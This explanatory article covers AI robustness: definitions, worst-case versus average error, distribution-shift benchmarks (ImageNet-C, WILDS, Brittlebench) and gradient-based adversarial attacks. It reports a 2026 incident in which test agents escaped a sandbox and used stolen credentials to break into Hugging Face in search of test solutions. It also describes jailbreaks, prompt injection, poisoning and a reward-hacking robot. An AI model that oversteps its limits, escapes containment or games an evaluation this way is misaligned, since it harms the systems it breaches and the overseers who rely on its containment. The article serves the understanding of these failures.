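# Robustness of AI Systems to Attack, Disturbance and Manipulation, and Its Place in Global Safety

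## What robustness means

In artificial intelligence (AI), robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended under a stated class of changes to its inputs, data or circumstances. These changes may be accidental, such as snow on a road sign, a new make of hospital scanner or a misspelt question, or they may be made by people who want the system to fail. Robustness matters because AI systems often score very well in tests and then do badly in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives several examples. A model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays got its good results by relying on irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the images. Another model had matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting a diabetic eye disease, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

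Robustness has no settled definition. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) analysed 560 papers and judged the notion "ill-defined". The general definition it reports concerns errors in a model's parameters, whereas *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines robustness in terms of changes in the input data.

### Models and the systems around them

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, a risk score or the next word. The output also depends on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers often called weights. An algorithm sets these during training by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error of the outputs and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Developers then try the model on test data, which are examples they kept out of training. A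 low error on the test data is good evidence that the model will perform well on new data of the same kind. If the data in use differ from the training data, which researchers call a distribution shift, the test result is much weaker evidence of how the model will perform.

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. An agent also takes actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as language models with planning, memory and tools, able to browse the web or run code and continue from the results with little human involvement in each step.

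An AI system consists of a model and the parts engineers build around it: filters on inputs and outputs, a memory, permissions that limit which tools the model can use, logs, and points at which a person must approve an action. These other parts largely determine how much harm a failure does. Qi, Li and colleagues point out that a planted instruction which produces misleading text in a chatbot can lead an agent to leak data or run unauthorised code. Conversely, a model that anyone can fool may do little damage if its permissions are narrow enough. Claims that a model is robust and that a system is robust therefore need separate evidence.

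### A relation with three parts

In everyday speech a coffee machine is robust, full stop. Freiesleben and Grote object that nobody can put such a claim to work until it is clear which situations count. On their account robustness is a relation. Something should stay stable (the "target") while something else changes (the "modifier"), within a limited range of changes (the "domain") and up to a permitted amount of movement (the "tolerance"). They also put it as a formula. The target *T* is robust to the modifier *M* over the domain *D* with tolerance *α* if

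for every *m* in *D*: *d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α*

Here "do(*M* = *m*)" means that someone sets the modifier to the value *m*, and *d* measures how far the target moves as a result. For most purposes, this means that a claim of robustness has to state the intended behaviour, the class of changes and the tolerated loss.

A maker might claim that a road-sign model's accuracy (the intended behaviour) falls by no more than two percentage points (the tolerated loss) when snow covers up to a fifth of the sign (the class of changes). Testers can check this claim, but a model that meets it may still fail when snow covers half the sign. It may also fail when someone puts a small sticker on a stop sign. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) opens with this example, in which the sticker can cause a model to classify the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Even when snow covers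 no more than a fifth of the sign, the model may lose too much accuracy for a buyer who can accept a loss of only one point. If the maker calls the model "robust" without specifying the behaviour, the tolerated loss and the class of changes, no test could refute the claim.

No maker can guarantee robustness to everything. Freiesleben and Grote cite the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results on the limits of learning, to argue that any model's performance will drop under some set of conditions. Somebody therefore has to choose the class of changes the model should withstand, and the choice depends on the use. Attackers are a central worry for the maker of a self-driving car but hardly one for an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus. The tolerance also depends on the use, and should be much smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

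Testers can also choose the wrong changes to test. Ben Braiek and Khomh acknowledge that people often fail to anticipate natural shifts, so testers fall back on artificial distortions, such as white patches on a traffic sign to stand in for snow. A model can pass such a test and still fail in real snow, because the test showed only that it was robust to the patches.

Strictly applied, the formula shows only whether a model is robust, but in practice researchers also want to know how robust it is. One simple measure that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe divides the model's accuracy under the change by its accuracy on clean data. A score near 1 means the change barely reduces accuracy. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 76% scores 0.8.

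### Attackers, averages and worst cases

When the changes come from an attacker, testers need to define the class of changes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what resources the attacker has. Tocchetti and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In a "white-box" attack the attacker can see the inside of the model, in a "black-box" attack only its outputs, and "grey-box" attacks lie between. A defence that stops a vandal with a sticker may do nothing against a competitor with a copy of the model's parameters.

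Attackers also change what testers should count. For an average-case figure, testers draw changes at random, or from typical conditions, and record how often the model errs. For a worst-case figure, they look for the most damaging permitted change to each input and count the model as right on that input only if it withstands that change. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), a work on the theory of learning, has the formal version: replace the ordinary error with the maximum error over a set of neighbouring perturbations (changed versions of the input) that is fixed in advance. With *U*(*x*) for that set, *y* for the correct answer and *h* for the model,

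worst-case error = average over (*x*, *y*) of the maximum, over *x′* in *U*(*x*), of [1 if *h*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, otherwise 0]

The gap between the two figures can be nearly 100 percentage points. For every image, a model might err on exactly one of 1,000 permitted alterations. It would then be right 99.9% of the time under random alterations, but never right against an attacker who can find the bad one.

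Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make the same point with a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times, but every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. Records of past accidents allow decent estimates of future ones, but last year's frequency of attacks is weak evidence about next year's because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to the system.

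The worst case is sometimes the wrong measure of robustness. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, a system is not robust if it fails under even one condition in the stated class, however unlikely that condition is. This may be far too strict for a system that nobody has a motive to attack, and an estimate that weights each condition by its likelihood serves better. Qi, Huang and colleagues add that training a language model to refuse, and filtering its inputs and outputs, reduces accidental harm even though determined attackers get round both. A successful attack on these measures therefore does not show that they are worthless.

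### Accuracy, reliability, security, alignment and safety

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a given set of inputs. Robustness concerns what happens to that share when the inputs change, so a model can have either without the other. A model that guesses and is right half the time on both clean and foggy images has a perfect score of 1 on the ratio above, but it is useless. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under ordinary conditions as necessary for robustness to be meaningful, but not as enough to make a model robust.

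Reliability is harder to separate from robustness, because writers use the word loosely. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, start from models that are accurate under training conditions and then fail in real settings, which other writers treat as a problem of robustness. MLSysBook's *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines its subject as the ability to maintain "performance and reliability" through system errors, malicious inputs and changes of environment. Ordinary engineering usage makes a useful distinction, though. A reliable device works nearly every time in its usual conditions. A fault that occurs once in a million uses barely reduces its reliability, but is enough to disprove a claim of worst-case robustness.

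Security is the protection of a system against malicious people. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker tries to change what the system does. Security also includes keeping data secret, so an attacker who extracts private training data from a model has breached its security even if every answer the model gave was correct. Robustness, unlike security, also covers disturbances that no attacker causes, such as fog or a worn-out camera.

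Qi, Huang and colleagues define safety in terms of the harm a system might do to the world outside it, and security in terms of the harm outsiders might do to the system. They trace the division to older industries such as nuclear power, where states negotiated over accidents and sabotage separately. The division persists in AI funding, where one US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme for that research. They worry that academics may call for "AI safety" rules that they mean to cover attacks, without saying so, and that legislators may then write rules that leave attacks out.

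A dispute over jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, illustrates the distinction. Critics say that when a jailbroken chatbot explains how to build a bomb, the explanation is too naive to help anyone. Qi, Huang and colleagues reply that the system should have kept refusing under attack. They argue that the failure is worth studying because the same failure in a more capable model could do much more harm. Both sides can be right, because a refusal can fail under attack without much harm following.

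Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. The definition of robustness takes the intended behaviour as given and covers only whether it persists under disturbance, not whether training produced it in the first place.

### Four hard cases

A language model that refuses every request is easy to build, and it would score perfectly if robustness were measured only by how rarely attackers get a model to misbehave. Rewording a request cannot change the model's answer, because the answer does not depend on the request. Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness is "trivially given" in such cases. The problem is that this measure covers only part of the intended behaviour. If the model should also help with legitimate requests, it fails on the first ordinary question, even without any attack or disturbance. A test of refusals is therefore worth little without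 a test of helpfulness.

A model can also be wrong because its answer stays the same. If a tester alters an image of a handwritten 2 a few pixels at a time until any person would read it as a 7, a model that still outputs "2" is wrong. The class of changes must therefore contain only alterations that do not change the correct answer, or the tester must update the correct answer along with the image.

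Hornischer turns a chain of this sort into a proof about "global" robustness, a technical term for robustness across all permitted inputs, not worldwide robustness. Suppose that whenever a model classifies a realistic image as a 2, it must do the same for every realistic image within some fixed distance. Suppose also that one can get from any realistic image to any other in steps shorter than that distance. If the first image is labelled a 2, the next must be too, and so on up to an image that is plainly a 7. The model must therefore label either every realistic image a 2 or none, so only trivial models, like the one that always refuses, meet the demand. The second assumption is open to doubt, and Hornischer offers it only as intuitively plausible, but his main theorem reaches the same conclusion without it. Near the border between a 2 and a 7, a small change should sometimes change the answer.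 Hornischer thinks a fixed margin everywhere is too strong a demand and a margin that may vary freely from input to input is too weak, and he sees more promise in a probabilistic notion.

Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, and it learns to push the dirt under the carpet. It does this reliably, even in dim light, on wet floors and with a dog in the way. This is a failure of alignment, because the robot doesn't do what its owners wanted even when nothing disturbs it. It would count as highly robust if "intended behaviour" meant whatever the robot reliably does. Making this behaviour more robust would make matters worse, because even fewer accidents would interrupt it.

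Something of this kind happened on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the internet. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to the company's statement of 21 July, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the sandbox. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the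 test, and tried to obtain them using stolen credentials, among other means.

It is hard to classify this as a robustness failure, because although the models were clearly meant to attack only the targets in the test, it is difficult to identify the change that made them do otherwise. On the published account, no outsider altered the inputs, poisoned the training data or slipped in an instruction. OpenAI calls the actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. It had removed safeguards on purpose and expected the models to attack things, though not to leave the sandbox to do so, which makes the missing safeguards hard to count as the disturbance. The agents pursued a narrow objective past every obstacle, which is closer to the cleaning robot than to the stickered stop sign. OpenAI's report lists persistence among its lessons for alignment, as something valuable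 that "can amplify misalignment".

In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, two experts differ about blame and autonomy. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own takes pressure off the company, since people decided to switch the safeguards off. He has a fair point about who chose the conditions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack "almost entirely self-directed". Neither expert describes an outside attacker. The Straits Times' later article *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes probing of Hugging Face from as early as 13 May, which researchers also attribute to OpenAI's own agents.

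Robustness is relevant here if the system being judged is the sandbox rather than the agents. The sandbox was meant to keep whatever ran inside it off the internet, and it was not robust against the models, which were the attackers in this case. OpenAI lists among its lessons for security that controls must be "robust and independent of one another". The break-in was therefore a failure of containment and alignment more than of the models' robustness, and a test that attacked the models with hostile inputs could have missed it.

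### Necessary for safety, but not sufficient

Ben Braiek and Khomh call robustness a cornerstone of safety, and in one sense it is necessary. If a system can do serious harm, the behaviour that prevents the harm has to persist under the conditions the system will meet in use, including any attacks. Otherwise, good behaviour in a test doesn't show that the system will be safe in use.

Robustness in that sense covers only behaviour whose loss would hurt somebody, and it applies to the whole system. A photo album that labels a dog as a cat in odd light is fragile but harmless. A system can be safe even with a fragile model if another part catches the model's mistakes. Qi, Huang and colleagues similarly call security "oftentimes" a precondition of safety, because a breach can lead to harm but need not.

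Robustness is not sufficient for safety, however wide the class of changes a system can withstand. A cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet can do so reliably in all conditions. A system may also do exactly what its operator intends, unaffected by any disturbance, when the operator intends harm.

### Kinds of interference

It helps to sort interference by when it enters a system, which can be long before anyone notices an effect. MLSysBook includes bugs and design flaws in software libraries, which can spread through a system without anyone intending harm. Intent is sometimes a matter of degree, because some people mean to change a system's output but are hardly attackers. Qi, Huang and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as with Microsoft's Tay, and Freiesleben and Grote mention loan applicants who make small transactions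 to raise a credit score.

| When it enters | Nobody intends it | Someone intends it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Samples that misrepresent the people or places the model will meet; measurement errors; wrong labels; bugs in the training code | Data poisoning: an attacker inserts or alters training data to change the model's behaviour. One result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input |
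| Release, when developers package the model, pass it on or connect it to tools | Errors in software libraries; faults that creep in when engineers compress, convert or adapt the model | Tampering with the parameters, for instance to strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify |
| Use | Noise, weather, worn sensors and hardware faults; distribution shift, as when patients, prices or habits change | Adversarial examples: inputs altered or built to make a model err. Jailbreaks. Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it follows against the wishes of its user or operator |

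## Disturbances nobody intends: noise, damage and unfamiliar conditions

Many AI failures involve no attacker. Tocchetti and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which once mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Researchers have often concentrated on other dangers. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that studies of attacks on computer vision tend to consider only small, mathematically bounded changes to an image, whereas in practice the problems come from rain, fog and people altering the scene.

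### Why a good test result can mislead

Developers usually take training and test data from one collection, so both come from the same hospitals, cameras or users. A model can then lower its error in both training and testing by using any pattern that runs through the whole collection, even one unrelated to the task. For example, the pneumonia model that relied on hooks could pass a test on X-rays from the same collection and still fail at a hospital whose X-rays show no hooks.

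*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which conditions change in realistic ways. In one, a model has to classify comments on online articles as toxic or harmless. Models can learn from such data to treat any mention of a religion or an ethnic group as a sign of toxicity, and then flag a harmless remark by someone who mentions being Christian. Koh and colleagues trained the same kind of model on these comments at least three times. Average accuracy was 92.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On the group of comments where the models did worst, accuracy was 56.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. An ordinary test, which measures average accuracy, would therefore not reveal how much the models differed on this group.

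### Damaged inputs, new populations and new answers

A little probability helps to separate the ways in which conditions can change. Let *x* be an input and *y* the correct answer. The chance of meeting the pair is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*)

where *P*(*x*) is how often the input occurs and *P*(*y* | *x*) is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input.

Corruption damages the input without changing the correct answer, so a bus in fog should still be labelled a bus. A change of population brings in undamaged inputs that were rare or absent in training. For example, one WILDS dataset contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to find tumours in tissue from a hospital it did not train on. In both cases the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes, while the relation between input and answer, *P*(*y* | *x*), may stay the same. That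 relation can also change. A model that estimates house prices from size and location will be wrong after a market crash, even though the houses have not changed.

This distinction affects which remedies can work. One model could in principle handle both clear and foggy streets, or all five hospitals, and more varied training data may be enough to achieve this. But a model given only size and location cannot predict the right price both before and after the crash, because the same input now needs two different answers. Developers have to retrain it or give it another input, such as the date. The Amazon product reviews in WILDS pose a similar problem, because a model that predicts stars from the text alone cannot match every reviewer's own standard for awarding them. One reviewer gave five stars to a pair of shoes while complaining that the colour fades quickly, and another gave four to a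 product whose only fault was a slight tilt.

Real shifts usually combine corrupted inputs with unfamiliar conditions. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attribute the variation in medical images to differences in patients, imaging protocols and equipment. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that most of the variation in tissue slides between hospitals comes from staining, which is closer to corruption than to a new kind of patient. Heavy enough fog also removes the information that a model or a person would need to recognise a bus.

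### Measuring corruption with ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to damage ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, including electronic noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression. They applied each type of damage at five levels of severity, producing 75 damaged versions of the validation set.

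Raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, the older network AlexNet. For a model *f* and a corruption *c*, with *E* for the error rate at severity *s*,

corruption error = [sum over *s* = 1 to 5 of *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*)] ÷ [sum over *s* = 1 to 5 of *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)]

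Suppose a model errs on 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of images at five increasing levels of fog, and the baseline errs on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 250 and 350, so the model's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. The mean corruption error is the average of these errors over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

A model can score well on this measure just because it is more accurate on all images. To measure how much corruption worsens performance, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean-image error from each term for both the model and the baseline. If the model above errs on 20% of clean images and the baseline on 45%, fog adds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percentage points to the model's error, for a total of 150, and 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 to the baseline's, for a total of 125. The relative corruption error is then 150/125,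 or 120%, which means that fog raises the model's error more than the baseline's, even though the model has the lower error at every severity.

ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor to AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative mean corruption error of 105.0%. Nearly all of its advantage on damaged images came from recognising objects better in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that between the two generations robustness "in itself has barely changed".

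They also measured how stable the classifications were, whether or not they were right, by altering an image in tiny steps and counting how often the answer flipped. When an image was gradually rescaled, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A defence designed against deliberate attacks cut such flips by about 41% on a version of the test with smaller images, even though attackers had already found a way round it.

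ImageNet-C scores are better suited to comparing networks than to predicting how one of them will do on a particular road. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test's own corruptions, because earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not cope with others, and a model trained on these 15 corruptions could look more robust than it is. Koh and colleagues add that models which withstand artificial corruption can still fail when the photographs come from a different dataset. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by contrast, quotes critics who think that ImageNet-C understates robustness in many uses, because it treats the model as having no prior knowledge of a corruption, even one it has encountered many times. A roadside camera in fog, for example, takes thousands of foggy images in a row, and a system could adjust to them.

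### WILDS and the worst group

In WILDS each example carries a label for its "domain", such as the hospital, the country or the user it came from. If a share *q* of the cases belongs to group *g*, and the model's accuracy on that group is *A*, then

average accuracy = sum over *g* of *q*(*g*) × *A*(*g*)

worst-group accuracy = the smallest *A*(*g*)

A model that is right on 95% of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and on 60% of the rest, has an average accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%, which hides the 60%. If the same model is used where the proportions are reversed, its average drops to 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged. No mixture of the two groups can push the average below 60%, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest the average can go when only the proportions change. This limit may not hold if the model meets a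 group that was not in the test, or if the cases within a group change. Worst-group accuracy also depends on somebody having recorded the right groups, and in a group of 20 cases one error changes it by five points.

The losses that Koh and colleagues found with the standard networks of the time were large:

| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
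| Detecting heads of wheat in photographs of fields | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Flagging toxic comments | From the average to the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | From the average to the 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

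Some of these losses are clearer evidence than others that unfamiliar conditions reduce performance. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out whatever the model trained on. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the new countries and tested both models on those countries. The 13.7-point gap between the two models is therefore due to the shift and not to harder photographs. For the tumours, they compared results on slides from different hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point loss may be due to slides that are harder to read.

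Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets partly because models lost accuracy on them. They also looked at other datasets where conditions changed without a large drop in accuracy, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations and the classification of reviews from different years. Because of this selection, WILDS can show how severe the effects of a natural shift can be, but not how common severe effects are.

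Special training methods did little to help. One method, Group DRO, minimises the error on the worst group in training instead of the average error. It raised worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the average of 92.2%. On tumours in a new hospital it scored slightly lower than ordinary training, and a method that pushes a model to process all hospitals' images alike did worse still, at 59.5%. The comments were the only dataset where the worst group was a known minority in the training data, so Group DRO could give that group more weight. It could not do this for the new hospital, which had supplied no training images.

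### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

Everyday disturbances for a language model include misspelt words, stray line breaks, unnecessary remarks and unusual phrasing. A person answering an exam question would hardly notice most of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recounts early findings that trivial changes of format could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and that logically irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems caused large swings. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which typing and grammar errors lowered performance by roughly 20% to 33%. The paper is concerned with people who go to court without a lawyer, whose questions are likely to be messier than those in legal benchmarks.

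In the most detailed recent test, *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They damaged words, for example with typing errors or extra spaces; padded questions with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks; added text, such as an emotional phrase or a role for the model to play; and paraphrased questions. To check that the altered questions were still equivalent to the originals, they had a language model judge samples of every kind of change and three experts label samples of the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all the crucial information was kept.

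The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost under the most damaging change of each sort, averaged over the six benchmarks. A typical change lowers accuracy less. For the Qwen and Llama models, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
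| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Damaged words made every model perform worse, while paraphrasing did little harm to any except GPT-5. But Romanou and colleagues had another language model write the paraphrases, and they note this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. People's own rewordings could do more harm. Real messages also tend to contain several faults at once. When the researchers applied two changes in succession to questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

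Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five model-written paraphrases. On average, a model changed its answer between wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse with paraphrases than with the original wording. Part of that loss may come from memorisation rather than fragility, because the original questions have been online for years and a model that has memorised some of them would look better than it is on the original wording. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this, though the trend they found across six benchmarks was not statistically significant.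 The effect was smaller in *Say It Another Way* (2025), where the MMLU accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell from 56.67% to 55.51% or 54.34%, depending on how the paraphrases were made.

Romanou and colleagues put a number on the instability by splitting up the variance of a model's results:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question across its versions

If a model always answers one question correctly and answers another correctly in half of its versions, the total variance is 0.1875. Of this, 0.125 lies within questions, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variance. This share was around half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are upper limits because each model ran only once on each version, so any randomness in its answers counts as sensitivity to wording. A model with a high share may still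 lose little accuracy, because an accurate model has little total variance.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single such change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, while Lunardi and colleagues found that the ranking of their 34 models stayed largely intact. Both findings can be right, because a ranking of six changes if just two closely matched models swap places, whereas the 34 models ranged in accuracy from 24% to 87%, so a shift of a few points would leave most of the order unchanged. A benchmark can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, but a lead of a point or two may disappear with a change of punctuation.

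Low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, are a different problem. A question in Yoruba comes from a population barely represented in the model's training data, so it has more in common with the new hospital than with the typing error. Both studies used English questions, so their small losses from paraphrase are no evidence that a model would do as well in Yoruba. An average weighted by number of users would hide a failure there, just as 91.5% hid the 60%, so accuracy should be reported separately for each language.

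### Have larger models closed the gap?

Larger models seem to be more robust. In the tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, the relative corruption error was 88.6% for the network ResNeXt-50 and 80.1% for its larger version, ResNeXt-101, so the larger network lost less accuracy to the damage as well as being more accurate on undamaged images. Llama 3.1 lost an average of 11.45 points across the four sorts of change at 8 billion parameters and 5.72 at 70 billion. Among the models with at least 16 billion parameters that Lunardi and colleagues tested, accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated (0.79).

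For the smaller models the correlation was negative, at −0.51. Several of the weakest scored about 24% on average, close to what a model would get by choosing the same option every time. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent despite its low score, which would help explain the negative correlation.

Some evidence also suggests that rewording has little effect on recent commercial models. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse what they remember about a user, repeated 50 of its cases in different words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% on one kind of misuse, and GPT-5.2's stayed at 52% on another. Gemini 3 Pro's changed more, from 68% to 76%, though that is a difference of four cases out of 50. A model's failure rate could also stay the same while different cases fail each time.

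However, damaged words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score almost as much as Qwen 3 32B's, and GPT-5 did worse than either. The 32B version of Qwen 3 is eight times the size of the 4B version, but its loss was only slightly smaller, at 7.54 points compared with 9.27, and the 8B version was far more sensitive to padding than the 4B one. *LANTERN* (2026) tested smaller open models on distorted benchmarks and found mixed results for size. Phi-4 lost 9.79% on a reasoning test where the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gained slightly, while on another change the small Gemma 2 2B had the largest loss, 9.71%. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop in a tiny model is weak evidence of robustness.

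GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason through the questions step by step, its accuracy rose, while the loss from damaged words shrank only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

On present evidence, machine-written paraphrases barely reduce the average accuracy of larger models, but these models handle typing errors only modestly better than smaller ones do. A loss of 6.5 points still matters, because it raises the error rate of a model that is normally right 90% of the time from 10% to 16.5%, and the extra wrong answers go to people who type badly.

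## Adversarial examples: inputs built to cause errors

An attacker can search for the change to an input that does the most damage, whereas fog and typing errors do not target a model's weakest point. For an image classifier, that change may be too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the results of such searches adversarial examples. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. In their best-known pictures, AlexNet classified a set of quite different photographs as "ostrich" after the changes. The search succeeded on every image they tried, with an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

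Random noise of the same size would have done almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Changes chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the model still labeled half of them correctly.

### How small changes add up

A linear image classifier multiplies each input *x*, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get a score. A classifier for road signs might answer "stop sign" if the score is above zero and "speed limit" if it is below.

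score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most *ε*. Raising an input that has a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering an input that has a negative weight. If the attacker moves every input by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Moving every input the other way lowers the score by the same amount. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and an *ε* of 0.01, each input shifts the score by 0.001, but together they shift it by 1.0. A stop sign that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model classifies it as a speed limit sign.

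Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half of them push the score up and half push it down. The typical total is 0.001 × √1,000, or roughly 0.03, so a random shift of 0.8 would be 25 times the usual size. The gap between coordinated and random shifts grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the coordinated shift is 10 and the typical random one is 0.1. This is why an attacker can shift the score so much on a large image by slightly changing each of its many thousands of pixels.

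Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its full range, in whichever direction most increased the error, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much.

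### From linear scores to neural networks

A neural network passes its input through many layers, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. For any given image, though, one can calculate how fast the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises as each pixel changes. This list of rates is the gradient. It does the job of the weights in the linear score, and it is cheap to compute, because training already relies on the same kind of calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" takes one step:

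*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. The paper also shows an image that GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, labeled differently after each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

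The gradient is accurate only close to the original image. Further away, the network's response curves, so one large step can miss the worst point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore used projected gradient descent, a search of many small steps, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The search starts from a random point near the image and recalculates the gradient after each step. If a step takes a pixel outside the permitted range, the search moves it back to the edge of that range.

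Extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist such changes, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each by up to 8. The network classified 56.1% of images correctly after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after 20. Testing it with only the one-step attack would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

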